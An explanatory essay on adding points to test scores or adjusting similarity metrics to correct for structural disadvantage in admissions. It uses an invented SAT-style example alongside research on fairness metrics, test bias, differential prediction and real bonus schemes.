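# Adjusting scores and similarity metrics to correct for structural disadvantage

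## Scores, metrics and what it means to adjust them

Colleges, employers and lenders choose among people partly by numbers such as test scores, grades and credit scores. Some adjust those numbers for people from disadvantaged groups before comparing anyone, either because they think the numbers understate what those people can do or because they want a fairer result. The most general form of this idea comes from a computer science paper, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which proposes that a fair procedure treats similar people similarly. Someone must therefore decide, for each kind of decision, how similar any two people are. The function that measures this is called a similarity metric. Ideally it captures the truth or, failing that, society's best approximation to it. The paper also allows for cases where a selector would want to "adjust" or otherwise "make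 up" a metric, and then use the synthetic version to decide who counts as similar to whom.

They give only one example at that point, in a footnote, where they write that some college admissions offices add a certain number of points to the SAT scores of students in disadvantaged groups. The College Board, a nonprofit, runs the SAT, a standardised test of reading, writing and mathematics that American colleges use in admissions. Total scores range from 400 to 1600, and the high-school class of 2026 averaged 1045, according to College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students in the Class* (2026).

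Adding points to a score also adjusts a metric, because the difference between two people's scores can be treated as the distance between them. Suppose a college adds 100 points to the scores of applicants in group B and none to those in group A. Distances within each group stay the same, and only distances between members of different groups can change. A B applicant who scored 1160 is now at distance 0 from an A applicant who scored 1260, and 100 points away from an A applicant who scored 1160, where the distance used to be 0.

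The footnote names no college and cites no source, but two well-documented practices are close to what it describes. The University of Michigan gave black, Hispanic and Native American undergraduate applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point admissions index, not on the SAT itself. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 2003 (PBS, 2003). The other practice is a preference in admissions decisions that could have arisen without anyone altering a score. *Admission Preferences for Minority Students, Athletes, and Legacies at Elite Universities* (Espenshade, Chung and Walling, 2004) analysed 124,374 applications to three private research universities from the 1980s and 1990s. Among applicants with similar SAT scores and other recorded characteristics, the odds of admission for black applicants were about 5.5 times those for white applicants. The odds for recruited athletes were about four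 times those for non-athletes, and the odds for relatives of alumni were about three times those for other applicants. Researchers can convert such preferences into points afterwards. For example, the athletes' advantage was equivalent to having an SAT score in the 1400s instead of the 1200s, approximately.

"Adding points" may refer to a rule that an office follows or to an outsider's summary of what the office did. In either case, the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for it. Dwork and colleagues describe their mathematical machinery as "agnostic" about whether the metric is correct. The procedure would run the same way on a metric that someone had adjusted for an excellent reason, a bad one or none, so a college using it would have to justify the adjustment on other grounds.

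### The terms

A raw score is the number that a test or record yields before any adjustment, and it need not be a simple count. College Board's *How Are Scores Calculated?* explains that an SAT score depends on which questions a student got right, how hard they were, and how likely it is that the pattern of answers reflects guessing. Two students with the same number of right answers can therefore get different scores. In 1995 the College Board also reset the scale so that the mathematics and verbal sections each averaged about 500. Espenshade and colleagues note that two years earlier the averages had been 478 in mathematics and 424 in verbal. An adjusted score is a raw score changed by a rule that depends on the person's group or circumstances. Neither the SAT's scoring method nor the 1995 change is an adjustment in this sense, because neither takes account of who the student is.

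The target is what the selector wants to know or reward, and the score only approximates it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) builds a theory of fairness on this gap. It separates a "construct space", the traits a selector would use if it could see them, from an "observed space", the measurements it has. Intelligence and grit are in the construct space, and the observed space holds measurements of them, such as an IQ result and a self-reported grit survey. One score can stand in for several targets, as the SAT has. It began in 1926 as the Scholastic Aptitude Test. *A century of the SAT* (Lamb, 2026) recounts that Harvard adopted it in 1934 to find scholarship students, and cites the Harvard testing specialist Andrew Ho, who says later redesigns moved it from games and puzzles towards what pupils learn in high school. A college looking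 for talent and one that wants to know who can pass first-year calculus may both look at the same SAT score of 1160, but they have different reasons to distrust it.

Friedler and colleagues define a group as a set of people who share a characteristic such as gender, race or religion. Their theory assigns each person to exactly one group, although people belong to several at once. Dwork and colleagues left this difficulty for future work.

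The cutoff is the lowest score a selector accepts. Few selective colleges rely on a cutoff alone. At the three universities Espenshade and colleagues studied, fewer than half of the applicants who scored 1500 or more were admitted, while about 2 percent of those who scored below 1000 were. The cutoff is a simplification, but it makes the effect of an adjustment easy to compute.

Structural disadvantage means unequal access to resources and opportunity that follows from social arrangements and not from a person's own choices. It can lower a score without any fault in the test. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, give the example of a group with less money, whose members more often have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. Their CVs end up weaker, and so do their actual qualifications. The CV is accurate; the disadvantage came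 earlier. (Friedler and colleagues use the similar phrase "structural bias" for something else, a distortion that enters when a selector measures people and that hits one group harder than another.)

Statistical parity holds when a selector chooses the same share of every group. For two groups,

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).

When parity holds, the selected people have the same group make-up as the pool they came from. Under a looser version, the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines of 1978, an employer may face a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate falls below four fifths of another's. Parity concerns only how many members of a group are selected. Dwork and colleagues point out that a hostile selector could therefore satisfy it by deliberately picking unqualified members of a group, then later cite those members' failure as a reason to stop picking anyone from that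 group.

### The running example

In this invented example, two groups of applicants take a test scored like the SAT. Scores in each group roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the college admits everyone who scores 1250 or higher. The two group means lie on either side of the real national average, but neither is taken from a real population.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Cutoff lies above the mean by | Share that passes |
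|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 150 | 1.00 standard deviations | 15.9% |
| B | 1000 | 120 | 2.08 standard deviations | 1.9% |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. To find the share that passes, subtract the mean from the cutoff, divide by the standard deviation, and look up how much of a bell curve lies beyond that point. With Φ for the proportion of the curve below a given point:

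- Group A: 1 − Φ((1250 − 1100) / 150) = 1 − Φ(1.00) ≈ 0.159
- Group B: 1 − Φ((1250 − 1000) / 120) = 1 − Φ(2.08) ≈ 0.019

So out of 1,000 applicants from each group, 159 from A and 19 from B get in. B's rate is about 0.12 times A's, far below four fifths.

The 100-point gap between the averages explains only part of this result. A high cutoff catches only the thin upper tail of each curve, where a modest shift in the mean greatly changes the share that passes. The rest comes from B's narrower spread. If B had the same standard deviation as A, 4.8 percent of B would pass instead of 1.9, so B loses more than half of the places it would otherwise have had. Any adjustment that deals only with averages will not correct for this difference in spread.

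The example also doesn't show why the groups differ. The test might be faulty, or B's schools might be worse. Dwork said in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, that if two groups perform very differently on a standardised test, a single threshold will not give fairness between the groups. That is true whatever caused the difference, but what a college should do about it depends on the cause and on what the college is trying to achieve.

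### Three purposes for the same 100 points

Suppose Jo, a B applicant, has a raw score of 1160, which is 90 points below the cutoff. If the college adds 100 points, she gets in with 1260. Friedler and colleagues sketch three philosophies that an admissions office might hold, and each could lead a college to add those points.

A college may adjust scores to correct a faulty measurement. It wants to know what applicants can do at the time they apply, and it believes that the test understates this for members of B, perhaps because the questions assume a background that members of A are more likely to have. On this view, Jo is already as capable as an applicant from A with 1260, and the added points correct the error. Dwork's interview gives a clear example of such an error, in which the ablest students in a minority go into mathematics and the ablest in the majority go into finance. A rule that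 identifies clever people by looking for finance students will work well for the majority and badly for the minority. A rule that treats studying mathematics in the minority as equivalent to studying finance in the majority is both fairer and more accurate, so the selector gives up nothing by making the correction.

Defending a score adjustment as a repair rests on a factual claim, and later results can count against it. If the test understates the scores of B's members by 100 points, B students with 1160 should later do about as well as A students with 1260. If they do only as well as A students with 1160, the college loses its main reason for calling the added points a repair, unless the later results are distorted in the same way as the test.

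The college may instead want to estimate undeveloped potential. It then accepts that 1160 accurately measures what Jo can do now, but holds that she would have reached 1260 with the schooling that A's members had. Dwork and colleagues attribute this idea to "at least one philosophy behind affirmative action", in which the original metric misses potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources. They conclude that one should match the strongest members of the disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group, rather than with people who have the same score.

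This claim needs a different kind of evidence, which is harder to get, about whether people like Jo catch up once they have the same resources as everyone else. Poor first-year grades would not refute it, since the missing schooling could depress those too. The claim is also ambiguous about time. Friedler and colleagues ask at what point in life a college should measure potential, and describe an office that cares about applicants' qualities at birth. Hertweck and colleagues likewise treat potential as innate, with a person's circumstances determining whether it develops. But what Jo could have become with a different childhood differs from what she can still become from the age of eighteen. A college that wants to reward what she could have become needs only the estimate, but one that wants good graduates has to consider what she can still become, and probably has to provide some of the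 missing resources itself.

Finally, the college may want to change who gets the benefit, whatever the score measures. It can accept that the test is accurate and that Jo has no more hidden potential than anyone else with 1160, and still add the points because it wants more students from B. Dwork and colleagues also mention this motive in their paper, calling it "social engineering" and giving geographic and ethnic diversity as examples. A study of the test's accuracy could not establish or refute this reason. The college has to argue that places should be spread this way, and that doing so justifies turning away the applicants who lose out.

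Hertweck and colleagues describe a case in which distribution is the only fairness concern. After a flood, a computer model sends rescue drones where they will save the most people. One group lives mostly in the dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, so a member of the city group is, say, ten times as likely to be rescued. Nobody has mismeasured anything, and we can suppose that no injustice led people to live where they do. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness still calls for equal chances of rescue, though they admit that this example is less secure than their others and that equality would have to be balanced against the number of lives saved. University places differ from rescues, but there too a case for equal rates need not rest on a bad test or an unjust past.

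Researchers disagree about whether these purposes are worth keeping apart. Friedler and colleagues note that one can believe groups are equal in the relevant trait, or that they are unequal but a selector should treat them as equal because the causes lay outside anyone's control. They put both views under one axiom, "we're all equal", because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that this hides the stage at which the difference arose, which matters for a moral assessment. They distinguish "measurement bias", which enters between people's abilities and their scores, from "life's bias", which enters between their potential and their abilities. Friedler and colleagues are right about the mathematics, since 1260 clears the cutoff no matter why the college added the points. But the objection otherwise seems right, because the purpose also determines how large the adjustment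 should be and who should receive it.

An adjustment that repairs the test should equal the test's error, which would be the same at any college with the same target. An adjustment for potential should equal the points lost to poor schooling, which vary from person to person. The size of an adjustment for distribution depends on how many members of B the college wants, and so on the cutoff and the applicant pool. A college can have more than one purpose, and might add 40 points for test error and 60 for lost schooling, but it cannot count the same points toward both.

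A second B applicant might also score 1160 but have attended an excellent, expensive school. If the test scores everyone in B too low by the same amount, this applicant should get the same 100 points as Jo. If the points stand for potential that bad schooling left undeveloped, there is little reason to give this applicant any. If the college just wants more students from B, the applicant's schooling makes no difference.

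## Whether raw scores understate what disadvantaged candidates can do

The case for adding points as a repair depends on how far the test is wrong, and about whom. A simple model splits each score into three parts:

observed score = ability + group bias + noise

Ability here means what an applicant can do at the time of the test, in points on the test's scale. Group bias is a fixed number of points that the test adds to or subtracts from the score of everyone in a group. Noise is luck on the day, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep. Noise averages out over many sittings, but a student in a group that the test is biased against loses the same number of points each time.

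Noise matters even when a test has no bias, because people with very high scores have, on average, had some good luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from ability and not from noise. For a test with reliability r, the best prediction is

predicted ability = group's average ability + r × (applicant's score − group's average score)

Suppose the test in the running example has no bias and a reliability of 0.9 in both groups. For an A applicant who scored 1250, the prediction is 1100 + 0.9 × 150 = 1235. For a B applicant with the same score, it is 1000 + 0.9 × 250 = 1225. The B applicant's score is further above the group average, so luck probably contributed more to it. A college that wanted only the most accurate prediction from such a test would therefore mark B applicants down slightly. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized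 Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, trace this kind of formula to the economist Edmund Phelps's 1972 theory of statistical discrimination.

Now suppose the test understates the ability of everyone in B by 40 points. B's average ability is then 1040 instead of 1000, and the prediction for a B applicant who scored 1250 rises to 1040 + 0.9 × 250 = 1265. That is 30 points more than for an A applicant with the same score. In this example, any bias above 10 points puts the B applicant ahead.

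### Why scores alone cannot settle it

The college knows that B's average score is 100 points lower than A's, but not how much of that gap comes from a difference in ability and how much from bias. Each row below would produce the same scores.

| Bias against B | Gap in average ability | Predicted ability, B applicant with 1250 | Predicted ability, Jo (1160) | B score that predicts the same ability as 1250 in A |
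|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1225 | 1144 | 1261 |
| 40 | 60 | 1265 | 1184 | 1217 |
| 100 | 0 | 1325 | 1244 | 1150 |

Testing more applicants would only measure the same 100-point gap more precisely. Retesting the same applicants would show how noisy the scores are, but every sitting would have the same bias. So the gap between two groups is not necessarily the size of the bias. The two are equal only in the last row, which is also the only row where Jo is as able as an A applicant with 1260.

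The first and last rows correspond to two assumptions that Friedler and colleagues state formally. The first, "what you see is what you get", holds when the distance between any two people's measured traits differs by at most a small amount from the distance between their true traits. The second, "we're all equal", holds when the groups have nearly the same distribution of true traits. They measure the difference between the distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's.

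The middle row satisfies neither assumption. Friedler and colleagues allow for this case, in which bias adds to a real difference. The equality assumption covers the spread of ability as well as the average. B's scores are less spread out than A's, so the two groups would still differ in ability if the bias were exactly 100 points. For them to be equal, the test would also have to narrow the spread of B's scores.

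A college that makes the wrong assumption about whether groups are equally able treats some applicants unfairly. Friedler and colleagues prove that selecting from each group at the same rate avoids discrimination when the groups are equally able. When they are not, the same policy is unfair to the group that is stronger at the task, because some of its members lose places to less able members of the other group.

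The same problem arises outside testing. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting which offenders will commit another crime. If police are likelier to arrest members of one group for the same offence, recorded reoffending rates will differ even when behaviour does not. The true rate is usually unobservable, so any reasoning about it depends on assumptions. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that many disputes about whether to treat similar individuals alike or to equalise groups are disputes about these assumptions. Someone who believes the test understates B can correct for that through either the similarity metric or a rule about group rates, and someone who trusts the test can choose a version of either that leaves the gap alone.

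A college can still look for evidence outside the score averages, in the individual questions or in what students do later.

### Bias in individual questions

Researchers look for bias inside a test by comparing members of two groups who have the same total score and checking whether one group gets a particular question right more often. Friedler and colleagues cite research of this kind that found the SAT's verbal questions work differently for Black test-takers, and they treat this as a reason to suspect structural bias.

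The best-known claim comes from Roy Freedle, a former researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT. In a 2003 article in the *Harvard Educational Review*, he reported that among students with the same total score, Black students did worse than white students on easy verbal questions and somewhat better on hard ones. He argued that easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings vary between communities, while hard ones use rarer words that students mostly meet at school. He proposed a second score counting only the hard questions. ETS researchers replied that the data were old, the measurement was inappropriate and the proposed scoring would itself be unfair. In 2010 Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson repeated the analysis with newer data, changing the method to answer some of the criticisms, and again found that verbal questions functioned differently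 for Black and white students.

The re-test makes it hard to attribute the pattern to one old dataset, but the pattern does not show how large the group bias is. If two people have the same number of right answers and one does worse on the easy questions, that person must do better on others. The method therefore compares questions with one another rather than with an independent measure of ability. It cannot show whether the easy questions understate Black students' ability or the hard ones overstate it. If every question understated their ability equally, the method would find no bias. These studies also concern older versions of the SAT, and later redesigns changed what the verbal section asks.

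### Later grades

College grades offer a more direct check, since students whose ability the test understates should earn better grades than others with the same score. Researchers call it differential prediction when students from different groups have the same score but perform differently on average. The test underpredicts a group's performance if the group does better than its scores suggest, and overpredicts it if the group does worse.

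A test can predict outcomes well overall and still understate what disadvantaged candidates can do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Higher Standards, Higher Completion Rates* finds that four-year colleges whose entrants have higher scores tend to have higher completion rates. That pattern could hold even if the test scored every disadvantaged candidate 40 points too low.

Studies of differential prediction have often found that the SAT overpredicts Black students' college grades, the opposite of what a bias against them would produce. The most detailed recent figures come from Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*. "Ivy-Plus" means the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. The study uses records from several of them for 14,620 students who entered between 2017 and 2023, excluding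 2020. It compares the first-year grades of students with the same SAT score or ACT equivalent, controlling for high-school grades, athletic recruitment, alumni parents and other facts on the application. The table shows how each group's grades differed from those of other students at a score of 1400.

| Group | First-year grade average, on a 4-point scale | Share with any grade of C+ or lower |
|---|---|---|
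| Underrepresented minorities | −0.11 | +10 percentage points |
| First in family to attend college | −0.07 | +5 |
| Low family income | −0.04 | +6 |
| Less advantaged high school | −0.03 | +1 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those for high schools. None of the groups did better than its scores predicted. The first difference is about as large as the effect of scoring 100 points lower on the SAT, which corresponds to about 0.11 on the grade average. For first-generation students the equivalent is about 60 points, and for low-income students about 35. The high-school estimate is the least precise. Within its margin of error, the SAT could underestimate students from less advantaged schools by perhaps 20 points, but not by much more.

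Friedman and colleagues conclude that the scores show no bias against less advantaged students. That is a fair reading of the direction of the results, but I would not treat the 100-point equivalent as a measurement of how much the SAT overstates what minority students can do.

The study can include only students who enrolled, and enrolment depends on the rest of the application. Rothstein (2026), in *University of California admissions and the SAT*, compares this problem to one in basketball, where height barely predicts performance among professionals because a short player who reaches the top league must be exceptional in other ways. Similarly, an applicant with a fairly low score who gets into a very selective college probably has other strengths.

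If a college gives group B a preference in admissions but not group A, applicants from group A need to be stronger on other factors to get in with the same test score. An admitted A student with a 1400 may then be abler than A students with a 1400 in general, while an admitted B student with that score is closer to typical for group B. In that case, B students would get lower grades than A students with the same score even if the test treated both groups identically. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test for bias is reliable only if these other factors relate to scores in the same way in every group. Espenshade and colleagues found large preferences at three private universities, which gives some reason to doubt that this condition holds, although those preferences date from decades earlier.

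Noise has an effect in the same direction. In the running example, an unbiased test overpredicts B by 10 points because B's average is lower. Selection and noise together could explain part of the difference in grades and perhaps hide a small bias against B, but it would take a lot of both to hide a large one.

It is also unclear how far Ivy-Plus results apply elsewhere. Elaine Allensworth, co-author of a 2020 study of Chicago public-school students, told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that high-school grades were "stronger and more consistent predictors" of college graduation than ACT scores. Friedman and colleagues find that test scores predict first-year grades better than high-school grades do at the Ivy-Plus colleges they studied. They suggest that tests may predict better in more selective settings, where many applicants have near-perfect school grades. Both comparisons are reasons not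 to assume that test scores are equally reliable at every college, though neither tests for group bias.

### What the score picks up from family background

Rothstein makes a different criticism, that the SAT predicts college grades largely because it reflects family background. The value of the parents' car would also predict college grades, since richer students tend to have had better schooling, but no college would call it a measure of merit. In Rothstein's comparison of four studies, controlling for background reduces the SAT's predictive weight relative to that of high-school grades by 23, 42, 62 and 79 percent.

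Those percentages need some care, partly because the coefficients that Rothstein lists for the last two studies imply falls of about 59 and 85 percent. More importantly, the SAT's relative weight can fall because high-school grades gain weight. In the University of California data behind the 42 percent figure, the SAT's coefficient drops only from 0.38 to 0.34, while the coefficient for high-school grades rises from 0.22 to 0.34. In the data of Friedman and colleagues, the SAT's coefficient falls more, from 0.166 to 0.099, but remains substantial among students from the same high school.

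Even if correct, this argument does not show that raw scores understate disadvantaged students' readiness. Rothstein says that family income predicts college grades, and that an SAT adjusted to remove its link with background would predict those grades less well. If the test understated poorer students' readiness by a large amount, the right adjustment should improve the prediction. Rothstein argues instead that prediction is the wrong goal for a public university, which should also recognise effort and what students achieve in their circumstances.

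### If grades carry the same bias

Using grades to check a test assumes that the grades are sound. Friedman and colleagues say so: their test supposes that colleges judge students "in a system without such bias". But instructors may mark some students down, or college exams may reward the same irrelevant background knowledge as the SAT. Some students may also have less time to study because they have to earn money. Leaving noise and selection aside, what the comparison measures is

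bias of the test against B − bias of the grades against B

with both in SAT points. If each is 40 points, the difference is zero and the test looks fair.

This objection is sound in principle, but it requires a large effect. If the SAT really understates the ability of underrepresented minority students by 40 points, something would have to lower their college grades by roughly 0.15 at a given level of ability to produce the observed deficit. Selection could account for some of that and biased grading for the rest, but anyone who relies on this explanation should offer evidence about the grading. The objection also depends on what a college wants to predict. A college can use its own grades, whatever their faults, to learn who will pass its courses as it now teaches and marks them, but not to learn who understands the material.

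Outcomes after college provide a partial check, because employers do not use the same exams. The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman report that SAT and ACT scores strongly predict success after college, while the three factors that give children of high-income families an advantage in admissions do not (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who gets into the best colleges and why?*, 2025). This makes it less likely that the SAT measures only skill at taking exams. It doesn't rule out a shared bias, since employers and graduate schools may favour the same people as colleges do. A strong overall relationship can also exist alongside a gap between groups.

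The University of California stopped considering the SAT in 2020, so later entrants may include students whom the test would have kept out. Rothstein reports that the share of Black, Latino and American Indian students among those admitted rose at the most selective campuses. First-year retention, the share of students who return for a second year, was higher for 2024 entrants than for 2018 or 2019 entrants, so there is no sign of mass failure. But retention is a coarse measure, and the pandemic and other changes in admissions make it hard to attribute either trend to dropping the test.

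### Readiness and potential

The discussion so far concerns candidates' readiness rather than their potential. *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* describes SAT scores as a mixture of talent, family resources, school quality and other factors, and argues that a high score is a bigger achievement for some students than for others. Friedman and colleagues also attribute poorer students' lower scores to differences in schools, neighbourhoods and other conditions throughout childhood.

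Studies of differential prediction cannot settle a claim about potential. If Jo's readiness is about 1144, her first-year grades will probably match that level, even if better schooling would have raised her readiness.

Growth would be better evidence. If Jo has potential that college can still develop, she should improve faster than an A student who starts at the same level and gets similar teaching. Results from later years, or from students admitted by class rank, are more direct evidence of this than first-year grades.

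### When correcting for bias improves selection

Helping a disadvantaged group can raise the quality of those selected when the selector's judgements are biased. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, work out when this happens. They study the Rooney Rule, adopted by the National Football League in 2002, which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head-coaching job.

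In their model, a committee chooses finalists from a majority group and a minority group. There are α minority candidates for every majority candidate, where α is at most 1. Potential follows the same power law in both groups. The chance that a candidate's potential exceeds t is t^−(1+δ), so a few candidates are far better than the rest. The committee judges majority candidates' potential correctly but divides minority candidates' potential by β, where β is above 1. If the committee would otherwise choose only majority finalists, the rule requires it to replace the lowest-ranked one with the best minority candidate.

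With two finalists and a large pool, write s = δ/(1+δ) and c = αβ^−(1+δ). The rule raises the expected total potential of the finalists exactly when

α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−s) × (1 + s/(1 + c))] > s × (1 + c)^(−1−s)

The left side is the potential that the minority candidate adds when the rule changes the outcome, and the right side is the potential lost with the displaced candidate. For any given α and δ, the rule helps if bias is above a certain level and hurts if it is below that level.

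That level can be high. With δ = 1 and groups of equal size, the threshold is about β = 1.85. To reach it, the committee would have to credit minority candidates with little more than half their true potential. If there are half as many minority candidates as majority ones, the threshold rises to about 2.86, because a smaller group is less likely to contain someone better than the displaced finalist.

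The thresholds are high because the rule takes effect whenever the shortlist has no minority candidate, whether or not the committee made a mistake. A committee that knew its own β could multiply its estimates for minority candidates by β and always choose the best finalists. Adjusting a test score is closer to this correction, and it works only if the adjustment is close to the true bias. If the test understates B applicants' ability by 40 points, a college that accepts those who score at least 1217 holds both groups to the same predicted ability. If it accepts B applicants who score at least 1150, it admits some with a predicted ability of 1175 while rejecting A applicants with a predicted ability of 1234.

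The theorem gives no evidence about whether bias exists, because it assumes equal potential in both groups, which is the point in dispute. Kleinberg and Raghavan's method for estimating β from past hiring relies on the same assumption. Under this method, there is no bias if the committee has hired minority candidates as often as random selection would. A shortfall counts as bias because the model allows no other explanation. A critic who thinks the groups differ in the relevant skill would interpret the same hiring record differently.

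### When one group's scores are noisier

A selector can remove all the bias from a score and still treat the groups unequally. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) identifies unequal noise as a separate source of discrimination. Garg and colleagues build a model of it in which a college sees several pieces of information about each applicant, such as grades, recommendation letters and a test score. Both groups have the same distribution of ability, with mean μ and variance σ². The college knows the bias and noise in each piece of information for each group, and predicts

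ability = [μ/σ² + Σ (score − bias)/noise variance] ÷ [1/σ² + Σ 1/noise variance]

where the sums run over the pieces of information. The college subtracts the bias completely. It can't subtract the noise, so it gives noisy information less weight and moves the prediction towards the average.

In a variant of the running example, both groups have an average ability of 1100 with a standard deviation of 140. Reliability is 0.9 in A but 0.7 in B, perhaps because the college knows A's schools better. The college admits everyone whose predicted ability is at least 1250.

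| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share admitted | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Chance of admission with true ability 1350 | 96% | 65% |
| Chance of admission with true ability 1200 | 8% | 11% |
| Average ability of those admitted | 1316 | 1305 |

B gets fewer places even though the groups are equally able and the college has corrected every bias. B's strongest applicants are admitted less often than A's because the college cannot tell them apart from lucky ones, while B applicants of more modest ability are admitted slightly more often than their counterparts in A. The admitted B students are also a little weaker on average, so someone who saw only their later results might wrongly conclude that group B was less able.

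A college that ignored the noise and applied the 1250 cutoff to the bias-corrected scores would get the opposite result. It would admit 15.5 percent of A and 18.5 percent of B, because noise spreads out B's scores and puts more of them above a high cutoff. Whether noise helps or hurts a group depends on how the college uses the scores. Giving everyone in B extra points would not help the college find B's most able members in either case, because that requires better information.

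There is some evidence that scores carry less information about some disadvantaged students. In the Ivy-Plus data, an extra 100 SAT points is associated with a grade average 0.08 points higher for first-generation students, compared with 0.11 for others. Less reliable scores would produce a flatter slope like this, but so could other things. But Garg and colleagues quote a University of California task force that found in 2020 that scores predicted better for underrepresented groups than for others.

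Dropping a test can hurt the disadvantaged applicants it is meant to help. If letters and transcripts measure the ability of the disadvantaged group, B, less precisely than the test does, removing the test makes B's best applicants harder to find. But requiring a test shuts out people who never take it. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that for every ten poor students who score as ready for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither test. In their model, dropping the test increases B's share of places only if B's access to the test is below a certain level. In simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improves both diversity and the ability of those admitted in some cases, and worsens both in others.

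Research on actual policies is similarly divided. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that when Dartmouth College made sending scores optional, some disadvantaged applicants withheld scores that would have improved their chances. Rothstein replies that other disadvantaged applicants got in because they could withhold low scores, and estimates from the study's figures that this second group was probably larger. The estimate is rough because Rothstein had to infer the numbers of low and high scorers from the reported standard errors.

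Klasik's review of the research, *College Admissions* (2025), finds that test-optional colleges enrol more minority and lower-income students on average, but also that tests can help identify promising students from poorly resourced schools. Barnum (2026) reports in *Who wins when colleges drop SAT requirements?* that scores predict academic success to some extent and that optional testing can help some disadvantaged students, though the effects are smaller than either side of the debate might expect.

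## Adding a fixed number of points

The simplest adjustment gives every member of a group the same bonus, b:

adjusted score = raw score + b, for members of group B

adjusted score = raw score, for everyone else

With one score and one cutoff c, this is the same as lowering the cutoff for B. A B applicant gets in when

raw score + b ≥ c

and subtracting b from both sides gives

raw score ≥ c − b

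Adding points to a group's scores selects the same people as lowering that group's cutoff by the same amount, however the scores are distributed. A college that adds 100 points to B's scores and keeps its cutoff at 1250 admits the same class as one that leaves the scores alone and accepts B applicants with 1150 or higher. Because only the gap between the groups' cutoffs matters, taking 100 points off everyone in A and lowering the general cutoff to 1150 would also produce that class.

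According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), University of Michigan admissions counsellors in 1995 looked up each applicant's grades and test scores in a table, with separate tables for minority and non-minority applicants. Counsellors using the non-minority table were to postpone a decision on Jennifer Gratz, who was white. They were to admit a minority applicant with the same grades and scores. In 1998 the university replaced the tables with the 150-point index and its 20-point bonus, and it said that this changed "only the mechanics, not the substance" of how it considered race. The two methods were probably not exactly equivalent, because a fixed bonus lowers the bar by the same amount for everyone who receives it, whereas separate tables can lower it by different amounts for different applicants.

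### Where points and cutoffs come apart

The equivalence no longer holds if the score goes into a weighted formula. When a test score has weight w, a bonus of b on the test adds only w × b to the total. For example, the 2026 admission rules in Chongqing, a city in south-west China, give eligible minority applicants 10 extra points on an entrance exam marked out of 750, or 5 if they apply for arts courses (Chongqing Municipal Education Commission's *重庆市教育委员会关于印发重庆市2026年普通高等学校招生工作实施办法的通知* (2026)). For most arts courses, the city rescales the exam score from 750 to 300 and gives it half the weight in a composite with an arts test. The 5 points therefore add 5 × 300/750 × 0.5 = 1 point to the composite.

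The stage at which the bonus is added also matters. In 2004, the State University of Campinas in Brazil, known as Unicamp, introduced a 30-point bonus for applicants from public high schools. *Redistribution without distortion* (Estevan, Gall and Morin, 2017) describes a two-phase exam whose final score is a weighted average of the first phase and eight subject papers. Unicamp adds the 30 points to that final score. If it had added them to the first-phase mark instead, an applicant to a course with two double-weighted subjects would have gained 30 × 2/12 = 5 points in the final score. The bonus does not help anyone pass the first phase, which eliminates about 70 percent of applicants before Unicamp adds the points.

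Adding points and lowering the cutoff can also have different effects when the score is used again. Suppose the college records Jo's raw score of 1160 as 1260, and the mathematics department later puts everyone above 1200 into the faster calculus course. Jo is then placed in a course meant for students with higher test results. If the college had lowered the cutoff instead, Jo's recorded score would still be 1160. The same problem arises when a college sends adjusted scores to a scholarship fund or publishes the average for its new class, because readers who don't know about the bonus will mistake the adjusted figures for test results.

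Finally, a lowered cutoff may apply to separate places. Chongqing's rules let universities admit minority students to special classes with scores up to 40 points below their lowest ordinary cutoff, and to preparatory classes with scores up to 80 points below it. These classes have their own places, so their entrants don't compete with ordinary applicants, as they would if they received 40 or 80 bonus points instead.

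### How large the bonus should be

In the running example, a bonus of 100 points raises B's average to 1100, the same as A's, but B's applicants are less likely to be admitted because their scores are less spread out. The cutoff of 1250 is 150 points, or 1.25 standard deviations, above B's adjusted mean, so 10.6 percent of B passes, compared with 15.9 percent of A.

To equalise the pass rates, the college has to put the cutoff the same number of standard deviations above both means:

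b = (mean of A − mean of B) + (1 − SD of B / SD of A) × (c − mean of A)

b = 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 130

| Aim | Bonus | Share of B that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 1.9% |
| Correct a 40-point bias in the test, allowing for noise | 33 | 3.5% |
| Equal averages | 100 | 10.6% |
| Pass rate at four fifths of A's | 113 | 12.7% |
| Equal pass rates | 130 | 15.9% |

The second row comes from the earlier calculation, in which a score of 1217 in B predicted the same ability as 1250 in A. A college that believed the bias was 40 points but added 130 would be using the other 90 for some other purpose.

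The bonus that equalizes pass rates also depends on the cutoff. It would be 160 points at a cutoff of 1400 and 100 points at 1100. So two colleges with the same applicants and the same aim but different cutoffs need different bonuses, and a college needs a new bonus whenever its cutoff moves. A bonus that varies along the score scale avoids this, and ranking people within their own group produces one.

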